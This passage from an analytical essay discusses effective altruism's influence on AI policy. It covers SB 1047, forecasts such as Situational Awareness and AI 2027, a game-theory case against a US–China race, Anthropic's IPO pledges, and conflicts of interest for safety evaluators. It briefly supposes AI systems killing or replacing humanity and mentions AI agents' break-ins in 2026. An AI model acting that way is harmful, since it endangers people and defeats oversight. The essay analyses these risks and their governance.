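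Opponents called SB 1047 an attempt to stop AI. The bill would not have paused development or limited how powerful a model could become, though its tests and audits would have taken some time, and the threat of lawsuits might have made companies more hesitant. Because the bill was vetoed, it caused none of these delays, so it is better evidence of what some effective altruists wanted than of how much they slowed AI down.

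### A premise in common

Molly White, a writer known for her criticism of the cryptocurrency industry, disliked how the OpenAI crisis had turned the debate into a contest between effective altruism and e/acc. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, she argues that both movements assume AGI will arrive soon. People who accept this assumption, she says, will mostly ask whether AI will kill everyone or cure every disease. Underpaid data workers, biased algorithms and artists' rights then seem unimportant, which benefits anyone who makes money from AI.

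White adds that both philosophies can justify almost anything. An effective altruist can take a job with a weapons maker and promise to donate the salary, and a follower of e/acc can dismiss any safeguard by claiming that it sacrifices future lives. She also observes that effective altruists still want to build AI, only more slowly. That is true of many of them, but not of Yudkowsky and others who want an indefinite halt.

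The best reply is that two rival movements can share a belief because it is true. When White was writing, language models could do only short tasks alone, but by late 2026 the best could complete some that take a skilled person many hours. This progress makes the assumption harder to dismiss as a convenient story, though it falls short of AGI. If AGI is close, preparing for it is not a distraction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also count against the idea that such warnings distract ordinary readers.

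White's point about money fits e/acc better than effective altruism. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies and gains when they face fewer rules. Moskovitz and Tuna gave away billions and funded a group that promoted a bill most of the industry opposed. But Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic, so he stood to profit from AI while funding its critics.

### Leaving out the far future

Matthew Barnett argued for accelerating AI on the movement's own forum, but his case has little in common with e/acc's. He thinks faster AI would bring billions of living people better medicine and much greater wealth. He leaves out effects over millions of years because he thinks nobody can predict them, and points out that housing experts disagree about what a policy will do in twenty years even though they have plenty of data. He also argues that nobody would start a ruinous war because of a calculation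 that it would pay off in a billion years.

Longtermists reply that extinction is an exception, because if everyone dies now, there will certainly be no people in a million years. Barnett answers that this argument works for an asteroid, which could leave the Earth lifeless, but not for AI. Machines able to kill everyone would presumably survive, build a civilisation and perhaps spread through space. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be terrible for the eight billion people who died, but it would not leave the universe empty, so he does not think Bostrom's huge numbers apply.

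His answer depends on what the machines would be like. If they had no experiences, a galaxy full of them might be worth no more than an empty one. Barnett sees no reason why computers could not support consciousness. But even conscious machines could have aims that most people would find pointless or cruel, and a person might care whether the future contained anything that humans value.

Barnett then compares deaths from AI with deaths from waiting. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The break-even point depends on how many deaths AI would prevent. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.8% of the world's population. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay saves lives overall only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If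 AI would have prevented a tenth of them, the threshold falls to about 0.08 points.

He doubts that a delay would achieve even that. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and he thinks AI is improving in the same way. He also rejects speeding up medical AI while holding back general systems. He thinks AI agents that can do many jobs will help human health far more than specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also thinks the abilities that make those agents useful are the same ones that make them dangerous.

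One reader pointed out that if people learn to live with a technology by using it, faster progress gives them less time to learn. Barnett's method also requires that someone be left to learn from accidents, as survivors and investigators were after aeroplane crashes. It would fail if the first serious AI accident left nobody able to do so. Barnett cited the good behaviour of current models as evidence that such an accident was unlikely, but the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make that evidence look weaker.

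### Could a slowdown work?

In *Palladium* magazine in January 2025, Landau-Taylor argued that effective altruists and rationalists were trying to slow AI down but had instead sped it up, and were about to speed it up again.

He blamed the two groups' warnings, money and recruits for the rise of DeepMind and OpenAI, and said their leaders had known this could happen. In 2013 he asked two prominent rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, whether raising the alarm might encourage people to build AI. He writes that both agreed it might, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk.

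He expected campaigners to make the same mistake with governments. He thought that if they convinced Washington that AI would decide humanity's future, officials would fund it for the armed forces, as they had done with other powerful technologies, rather than stop it through regulation. The officials would probably employ the same researchers.

He also denied that extra time would help. A delay from 2027 to 2032 would be useful only if society handled AI better in 2032, and he thought American institutions were getting worse. Since nobody knew when AGI would come, a delay could push it into a less competent period as easily as a more competent one. The campaigners could not promise to manage AI better, because they disagreed about whether safety tests for models were useful or gave false comfort, and whether to stay ahead of China or seek a treaty with it. He advised them to improve governments,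 universities and companies in general.

Landau-Taylor's example of nuclear power weakens his prediction about governments. The United States built thousands of nuclear weapons, as he would expect, but it also regulated civilian reactors so heavily that it built few new ones for decades. A government that takes AI seriously might likewise pay for military systems and restrict commercial ones. That could be a bad result, but it might well delay commercial AI.

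Landau-Taylor's argument about delay also considers only how well institutions work. Delay also helps if researchers use the time to find methods for controlling AI, or if hospitals and banks use it to repair their computers. Katja Grace had made a similar point in her case for slowing down. A government in decline could still benefit from a safety test that did not exist five years earlier. Landau-Taylor would presumably reply that nobody can count on such discoveries, and that the campaigners had not said which policies would produce them.

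## 2024 to 2025: short forecasts and the race with China

In January 2025, Landau-Taylor warned that talk of all-powerful AI would lead Washington to pay for it. A commission set up by the US Congress had already proposed this two months earlier, when it called for a crash programme to build AGI before China did. Some effective altruists blamed their own movement, because people with ties to it had been predicting AGI within a few years and those predictions seemed to have become a reason to hurry.

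### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, on 4 June 2024. He had worked at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford and FTX's Future Fund, then on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In a forum discussion that Ben West started, members disagreed about whether he still counted as an effective altruist. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) mentioned his roots in the movement and his interest as an AI investor. By September he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his Stanford Digital Economy Lab biography (2024). His forecast needs careful checking because he stood to gain if people believed it.

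In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He reached that date by extending trends. In his view, OpenAI's models had advanced from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The computing power used for training was roughly tripling every year, and better algorithms roughly tripled what that computing power could achieve. Together, these trends multiplied effective computing power by about ten a year, or about 10,000 over four years.

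He also counted on "unhobbling", changes that let a model better use abilities it already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out a project. Another jump like the last one would produce AGI. Hundreds of millions of copies could then do AI research and make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

The 10,000-fold increase measures only what goes into a model. Aschenbrenner got from there to AGI by comparing models with schoolchildren, but a model that passes a student's exams may still be unable to do an adult's job. Kannegieter (2024) objected on the legal site Lawfare that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Progress in 2026 makes the forecast date look less far-fetched than it did in 2024.

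In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that the date mattered to governments because even a short lead in superintelligence might decide a war. If superintelligence could do decades of military research in a few years, a lead of one to three years might be as decisive as the 20-to-30-year technological lead that an American-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thought China could compete by building power stations faster than America and stealing its algorithms.

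He also thought a lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that it could control its systems, while a country two months ahead would not risk it. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that understood AGI well enough to fear it would also understand how much it could gain by breaking the treaty.

Aschenbrenner applied the argument for careful AI companies to countries, and his version has the same weakness. He told readers to assume that China would make an all-out effort, but he did not consider how far an American effort might provoke one.

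He predicted in *IV. The Project* that the US government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He doubted that start-ups could keep out Chinese spies, and he did not want a chief executive or a "random nonprofit board" to control such a weapon. He wrote that special governance structures at AI laboratories had collapsed the first time anyone tested them, presumably referring to OpenAI's board.

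Aschenbrenner said his main claim was a prediction, not a recommendation. But he also called the project the "only sane" option, so officials could reasonably read his claim as advice.

### The commission's proposal

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to a news summary posted by Larks (2024), *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, the commission stressed partnerships with private companies but gave no specific investment strategy. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* criticises the commission for explaining so little about a proposal that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and give the government something close to command over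 any resource the race required.

David Mathers, a forum member, searched the commission's report for Aschenbrenner's name and did not find it, though he noted that this proved little. The idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence was also older than Aschenbrenner's essays. Harris and Harris (2025) write in *America's Superintelligence Project* that people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years, and that it reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner. Altman had used the same comparison in his 2015 email to Musk. Mathers guessed that Ivanka Trump's sharing of *Situational Awareness* on Twitter might matter more than the commission, because her father valued personal loyalty so much.

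In a comment on Larks's post, a member called sapphire described crying all day over the news and wrote that effective altruists had been "totally careless and self aggrandizing". Michael Dickens wrote that he did not feel he had contributed. Another member asked whether the movement had made Aschenbrenner write his chapter on China. Oliver Habryka replied that a non-trivial part of Aschenbrenner's influence and intellectual growth came from the movement, and that Holden Karnofsky had mentored him.

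Members also argued about limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many AI policy specialists close to the movement had supported. Karthik Tadepalli called the limits a declaration of hostility that made sense only to someone who already expected an arms race. Habryka did not go that far, but he thought they probably made a race worse. He had come to think that the movement's future policy work might do more harm than good, partly because the limits had been celebrated as a policy success.

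In West's discussion, a member called Dicentra defended the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy had helped found. Dicentra recalled that its early research had shown Chinese AI to be less advanced than officials believed, which should have calmed fears of a race. Another participant found two people from the think tank among those who had testified to the commission, and judged from a quick reading that neither had clearly asked for a race. A third had heard that policy staff close to Open Philanthropy largely agreed with Aschenbrenner about China, but gave the rumour only even odds of being true.

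Most members who joined these discussions opposed a race, but organisations in the movement had employed and taught the man who made the idea popular. This connects the movement to the idea, but it does not show that the movement asked for a Manhattan Project or that the commission got the idea from the movement.

Some of the proposal's opponents also came from AI safety. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI in a paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI (Fortune, 2025).

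### *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and three others. It follows an American company and its Chinese rival as they race towards superintelligence. In one ending, the race continues and AI wipes out humanity, while in the other, the Americans slow down long enough to regain control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that the scenario, unlike Aschenbrenner's essays, predicts a race without endorsing one.

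Vice-President J. D. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI got out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

AI 2027 was named for the year its forecasters thought most likely, though they considered a later date quite possible. In November 2025 Kokotajlo put his own estimate at around 2030. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but an official who took 2027 as a deadline might have acted before hearing of the revision.

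### How a forecast might come true by being believed

In the critics' account, a forecast persuades officials that AGI is close, and they fear that another country will build it first. They then fund AI development and remove rules that slow it down, which speeds up AI progress and makes the forecast come true.

Some evidence supports the first step. Vance read *AI 2027*, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention reports that *Situational Awareness* was influential in American policy circles. But officials could have heard much the same from the companies. *The case for AGI by 2030* reports that the heads of the leading laboratories became more confident around the start of 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for instance, changed his estimate from "as soon as 10 years" to "probably three to five years away" within months.

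The fear of losing to China is well documented. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory "imperative". OpenAI has argued that rules on copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. However, a government can want to beat China in AI without expecting AGI, just as it can want to lead in aircraft or chips.

The evidence for a flow of public money is weaker. President Trump endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres, but the technology companies and investors behind it had their own commercial reasons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI. In December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still competitors, although Aschenbrenner's forecast period for a merger runs to 2028.

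AI progressed quickly after these forecasts, but it would have done so even if the forecasts had been accurate without influencing anything. Aschenbrenner extrapolated trends in spending and research that companies had already started by 2024. To show that his essays helped make his predicted date come true, critics would have to find a data centre that was built, a budget that was approved or a rule that was repealed because an official believed the essays.

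### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that if America races to AGI because it expects China to, China may conclude that it has no choice but to race too. They cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor the evidence on its investment showed that it was racing to AGI.

They start by accepting, for the sake of argument, race supporters' beliefs that AGI is possible soon, that it would let whoever controlled it dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who gets it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. They also give three other reasons for speed. AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so getting it sooner is better. Safety researchers may need more powerful models to study and to help them. And if AI starts to improve itself, a small lead could quickly become a large one.

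On these assumptions, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, as in Katja Grace's simplest model, where each side does better by building whatever the other does. The table shows one country's payoffs as a supporter of racing sees them, and then after each of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's three changes.

| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
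| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, if the rival holds back, racing earns the country 4 instead of 3. If the rival races, racing earns 2 instead of 0. So each country races, and both earn 2 when they could have earned 3 by both holding back.

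The first change reflects the dangers of haste and assumes, like the 2013 model of competing teams, that those who race give up some safety. Even a perfectly obedient AI could help a dictator seize power, or lead a rival to start a war before falling too far behind. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to find the quietest nuclear submarines and destroy an enemy's deterrent. He saw this as a reason to win the race, but it would also give the losing side a reason to attack first.

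Racing would also leave less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities would also be less useful, because a country in a race may be unwilling to stop when a test finds one.

The second change reflects doubt that leading in AI would let a country dominate its rivals. The lead may need to be many generations of AI, and a rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Aschenbrenner also thought American laboratories were easy to steal from, but he concluded that the government should secure them.

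After these two changes, a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back. It earns the same if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The third change makes restraint attractive by raising the payoff when both hold back from 3 to 5. The game is now a stag hunt, in which each country does best by copying the other, as in Grace's model with a risk of disaster.

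With the numbers in the last row, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, and a different value for defeat changes that threshold a great deal. If losing to a dictatorship were worth −10 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to about 85%. If a race between both countries were worse than defeat, restraint would be best even against a rival certain to race.

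Much of the disagreement is therefore about how bad it would be for China to win the race. In the forum discussion, Habryka reported that many effective altruists in AI policy considered AI with China's values about as bad as AI that nobody could control. Dickens thought this view unreasonable because China's values presumably include people existing and mostly having good lives.

The argument depends mostly on cooperation, which is also its least certain part. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest joint safety research, inspections and severe sanctions for cheating, and point out that rivals cooperated during the Cold War, but they do not estimate how likely an agreement is. Inspectors could monitor the large data centres that training currently requires, but Aschenbrenner's worry about cheating would be more serious if better algorithms made those data centres unnecessary.

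Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure about deterrence, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed as the alternative to a race. Under that plan, countries would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. If laboratories became too secure for hackers and spies, a government might be able to carry out the threat only with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race, a situation they think nobody is in.

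### AGI as "deep hype"

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes the broader charge that forecasts of AGI keep attracting money and attention whether or not they come true. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints its buyers, but deep hype rests on promises to transform civilisation at some vague time in the future, which nobody can check now.

He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain such hype. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, rivalry between countries, human survival and ethics. In 2024 Altman said superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean six years or fourteen. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that AI would count as AGI once it had made at least $100 billion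 in profit. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion to pursue AGI, although researchers still disagreed about what the term meant.

Like Gebru and Torres, Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that warnings and promises about AGI both make its builders seem indispensable. He adds that longtermism lets investors present a gamble as a duty to future generations, and that talk of an arms race with China helps justify projects such as Stargate.

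He argues convincingly that vague promises let company leaders ask for money now and put off being held to account. But he analyses public statements and does not measure whether they changed what any investor or official did. Some forecasts are also easy to check. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and Aschenbrenner's date is 2027.

The study also calls AGI infeasible and rooted in speculation instead of scientific progress, a claim that is much harder to defend after the advances of 2026. Like the TESCREAL acronym, the study groups Yudkowsky with his opponents, in this case "cyberlibertarians" who reject democratic regulation of technology.

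### Would silence have helped?

One forum commenter told members that they could not act shocked at the commission's proposal. The commenter argued that because members had spent years saying superintelligence was near and immensely powerful, some listeners were bound to ignore the warnings and try to build it first. A defender asked whether members should have lied, and said many people in AI safety had in fact kept quiet about what AI could do. The defender thought this silence had probably not helped much, because anyone can see the power of AI once it starts to arrive.

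The defender is probably right that silence could not have hidden AI's importance for long. ChatGPT had already made AI famous when Aschenbrenner wrote, and the heads of AI companies were making their own predictions. But silence might still have affected when governments paid attention and what they heard first. An official who learns about AGI from a company that wants fewer rules may respond differently from one who learns about it from a safety researcher.

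West once thought it silly and self-important to avoid discussing AI's power for fear of starting an arms race, because defence officials would not listen to "random internet charity nerds". *Situational Awareness* changed his mind. Forecasters can try to control how officials respond by describing the dangers of a race along with their predicted date, as *AI 2027* did. But Vance had read a scenario in which racing could end in extinction, and he still worried that China would not stop.

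## 2025 and 2026: AI wealth returns to the movement

While officials worried about losing to China, investors drove up the valuations of the American AI companies they expected to succeed. They valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and about $1.5 trillion in November, when it first sold shares to the public. The company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, and about half of its staff have pledged some of theirs.

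Critics had said that AI progress would enrich effective altruism, and the founders' pledge shows how that could happen. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledge at about $37.8 billion. By November it was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The pledge's value had almost tripled, though the founders had not promised anything more.

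### Promised, expected and paid

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with regulators on 26 October. On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a public offering. The table shows the status of the main promises a few days later, mostly as reported in Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026).

| Money | Approximate value | Position in late November 2026 |
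|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding; no dates, amounts or recipients |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 | Shares already in the fund; no timetable for grants |
| Company's match for staff gifts | $53 billion at $95 | Expected when staff give |
| Staff pledges | $23 billion at $95 | Pledged; many staff cannot give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
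| Research on AI and jobs | $200 million | Committed |
| Claude Corps, a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI | $150 million | Pledged |
| Gift for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits | $50 million | Pledged through 2027; first $500,000 paid |
| Public First Action, a political group that wants AI safeguards | $40 million | Given during 2026 |

The first four rows total about $248 billion at the offering price. Canelakes reports only $40.5 million of the money in the table as having reached a recipient, and nearly all of that went to a political group. The first $500,000 for the Bay Area went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a firefighters' toy programme and similar local causes, which effective altruists usually pass over in favour of causes in poorer countries.

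The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so its shares have not yet left Anthropic's control. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money.

Anthropic's donation-matching scheme for staff is more generous than most. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee donates, and one for every share from a newer employee. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to match donations, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026). Other shareholders bear part of the cost, as Weinberg pointed out before the IPO in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

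Some of this money may never arrive. The founders can withdraw their pledges, and most of their shares may stay locked up until November 2027. Staff can put shares into donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but don't have to pay anything to a working charity in any given year. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks AI donors may feel more urgency.

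The amount that will reach effective altruist groups is also unknown, because the pledges are not broken down by cause. Faisal names GiveWell and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, as likely recipients. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo expects some of the windfall to benefit wild animals.

If even a tenth of the staff pledges and matching gifts went to the movement's organisations, those organisations would receive about $7.6 billion at $95 a share. That is nearly as much as Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, has directed since 2014, which Pollard puts at a little over $8 billion.

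### How close Anthropic is to the movement

Torres treats Anthropic's money as the movement's money. The evidence for this is good for some of the founders and weaker for the workforce.

*With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) draws on a *New York Times* investigation that traced Dario Amodei's involvement in the movement back to 2008. In 2010 Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about whether to give $10,000 to a tuberculosis charity or to one that vaccinated African children. He at first leaned towards the tuberculosis charity because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. In 2023 he said he was not an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it".

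Daniela Amodei's 2017 wedding website said that she and Holden Karnofsky were excited about effective altruism. In 2025 she told *Wired* that she did not identify with the label, which she called "a bit of an outdated term". Ben Mann, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote a 2019 blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have signed Giving What We Can's pledge.

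Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory. But Anthropic had 5,300 employees by November, so most of its new millionaires probably have no formal connection to the movement. They may still follow its advice on giving, since the colleagues who have thought hardest about charity are likely to be effective altruists.

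Torres fears a repeat of the Bankman-Fried affair. William MacAskill had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn a fortune and give it away. Torres accuses MacAskill and others of praising Bankman-Fried for living modestly while he flew on private jets and lived in a $35 million penthouse. Torres adds that Effective Ventures, the parent body of the Centre for Effective Altruism, spent $18.5 million on an Oxfordshire mansion for conferences.

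The comparison with FTX is a fair warning about how people behave when money is plentiful, but it applies less well to where the money comes from. Courts clawed back grants that FTX had funded by fraud, whereas Anthropic sells a real product. Jeff Kaufman, a member of the movement who has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that charities could keep gifts of Anthropic shares even if the whole AI industry collapsed.

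Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, complains more broadly that the technology industry uses the movement to clean up its reputation. If that is the purpose of the pledges, they have not worked very well so far, since they brought Anthropic a good deal of hostile attention in the weeks around its offering.

### Gifts to the groups that judge the companies

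In early 2026 a member of the movement's online forum set out how the money might affect the oversight of AI companies:

1. Effective altruists concluded that AI safety was one of the world's most important problems.
2. Some of them therefore went to work for AI companies.
3. The companies, above all Anthropic, became very valuable and made their staff rich.
4. The staff give money through funds and advisers that the movement built.
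5. Some of it goes to groups that test or criticise the same companies.
6. Those groups become less able to reach conclusions that would cost their donors money.

The writer compared this to a drug company funding the institute that evaluates its drugs. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the institute will find it hard to announce that a drug does not work. Donors can have this effect without threatening anyone. Anthropic's staff are likely to see a group whose tests help the company release models as useful, and one that wants the company to stop as a poor investment. One reader added that the process starts at hiring, because people who think nobody should build such models seldom apply for jobs building them.

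Anthropic has been through the first three steps. The fourth has started, but most of the money is still locked up, and the last is a prediction.

Karnofsky has acknowledged the problem. He led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy. The revised policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires that reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. He noted afterwards that many Anthropic employees move in the same social circles as AI safety researchers and could become a major source of donations to potential reviewers.

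The reviewers' rules on accepting AI industry money vary. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and MIRI had no published policies on gifts from staff at frontier companies.

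Even METR's rule, as METR described it, has gaps, though METR says its practice is stricter. The rule covers executives but not ordinary engineers, whose gifts can also pass through a grantmaker that combines them with other people's money. A stricter rule would trace donations back to the original donor, which is difficult when they go through a donor-advised fund.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, handled their conflict of interest differently. A spokesperson told the *New York Times* that in 2025 they moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, but did not name the nonprofit. This removes the suspicion of greed, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic grows.

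The staff scheme also creates a conflict of interest, even for people who want nothing for themselves. The fund, the staff pledges and the matching gifts together cover about 1.64 billion shares, so each $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.6 billion to what charities may receive. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for each 50% rise in the company's value.

If an employee thought Anthropic should stop training new models for six months, but expected this to lower the share price by $10, charities would stand to lose about $16 billion. Even an employee who didn't care about their own fortune could worry about the children whom $16 billion of bed nets would have saved. The scheme therefore gives effective altruists a moral reason to want Anthropic to grow quickly, which is one way the new money could speed up AI development. This example doesn't show that any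 employee has reasoned this way.

### Cases where money could have mattered

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says Coefficient Giving refused to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal is weak evidence of this, because a funder may think protests do not work. Coefficient Giving also supported the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored SB 1047, a Californian bill that most of the industry opposed.

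The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has since become one of the harshest critics of effective altruists inside AI companies. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, printed Elmore's accusation and disclosed the connection. In both cases the movement's money did not prevent criticism, although a funder can tolerate a hostile article more easily than a campaign to shut down the company that its future donors own.

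Some people have given up money to speak out. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there and warned that AI could end humanity. Employees receive their first shares after six months, so he left with none, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up a large part of his family's wealth to speak freely, as MacAskill noted in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025).

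People like Coxon and Kokotajlo show that not everyone's opinion depends on money, but people tell their stories because they are unusual. An employee who keeps quiet until the shares arrive does not appear in the news, and a research group that drops a project to please a donor is unlikely to announce it. It is therefore hard to confirm or rule out the last step in the critics' argument from individual cases.

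The forum writer therefore proposed tests for the next five years. If the worry is right, Anthropic shares should supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. METR's budget should also lag behind those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless governments or other outsiders step in. The writer would admit being wrong if most of the money came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. The test of how fast campaigning groups grow is the least reliable, since donors might also give them less because they doubt that campaigns succeed.

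Governments and older foundations now pay for some AI safety work, and more of their money would weaken the whole chain. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and critic of the movement, thinks voluntary oversight will not withstand competition unless some authority can hold the entire industry to account. He still expects Anthropic's staff to honour most of their pledges.

Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for access, not just money. METR's rules on donations did not stop Anthropic from removing evidence from METR's October 2026 report on the company. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to see its models has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, whoever funds the evaluator.

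### The fear of a future without people

Williams wants humanists to take the lead, partly because he thinks effective altruists are too open to handing the future to AI. Selling all their Anthropic shares would not address this objection.

Hendrycks's *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) expresses the same fear. It argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

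A strict utilitarian could reach this view by counting only the total amount of happiness, which makes a happy machine matter as much as a happy person. Bostrom's old estimate allowed for 10³⁸ simulated minds at once, vastly more than the eight billion people alive now. Someone who expected AI to fill the universe with happy minds whether or not humans survived could consider a 20% chance of human extinction a minor drawback to getting started.

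But the reasoning changes if the machines might feel nothing, or if an AI that killed everyone would have no interest in creating happy minds. A 20% chance of disaster is then a 20% chance of losing almost everything the utilitarian values, and by Bostrom's arithmetic it is better to wait. Nobody knows how to test whether a machine is happy, but a utilitarian would have to be very confident about both points before taking the gamble.

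No one knows how many people at AI companies think this way. Matthew Barnett's public argument about AI replacing humanity came close to this view, but he still called that outcome terrible for the people who would die. MacAskill wants the movement to study the welfare of AI systems and what rights they should have, but that does not commit him to replacing people. The charge is most serious if it applies to a few senior executives, because they could take such a risk on everyone's behalf.

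### Has AI taken over the movement?

Grants give the best measure of the movement's priorities. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) used an outside database to add up Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025:

| Cause | Grants in 2025 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety | nearly $490 million | 58% |
| Global health and development | about $150 million | 18% |
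| Everything else | about $200 million | 24% |

This reverses the older pattern, in which global health received far more than AI. It is also well above the 39% that even highly engaged members wanted for such causes in the 2024 survey, and members have no vote on how the movement's largest funder spends its money.

In Compact, a conservative magazine, William Thibeau counts $1.25 billion in 2025 grants from six funders aligned with effective altruism. If Coefficient Giving is one of the six, it supplied about two-thirds of that total. Thibeau wants Congress to make such funding networks disclose their grants, a demand that many of the movement's left-wing critics could support.

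Jacob Davis, writing in Jacobin, argues that AI safety now fails the movement's own tests. He says the problem is not tractable, because nobody has a reliable plan for making AI safe, and not neglected, because the field includes a company worth $1.5 trillion. He concludes that the grants mainly support a comfortable circle of conferences, fellowships and think tanks for people like the donors.

Davis's point about neglect confuses commercial investment in AI with funding for independent safety work. Investors paid for Anthropic to build models and win customers, and a rich AI industry may increase the need for independent safety work without funding any of it. Davis has a better case on tractability, since members of the movement disagree about which safety research works. But funding totals by cause cannot show that the movement is funding itself, which would require checking how many recipients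 belong to it.

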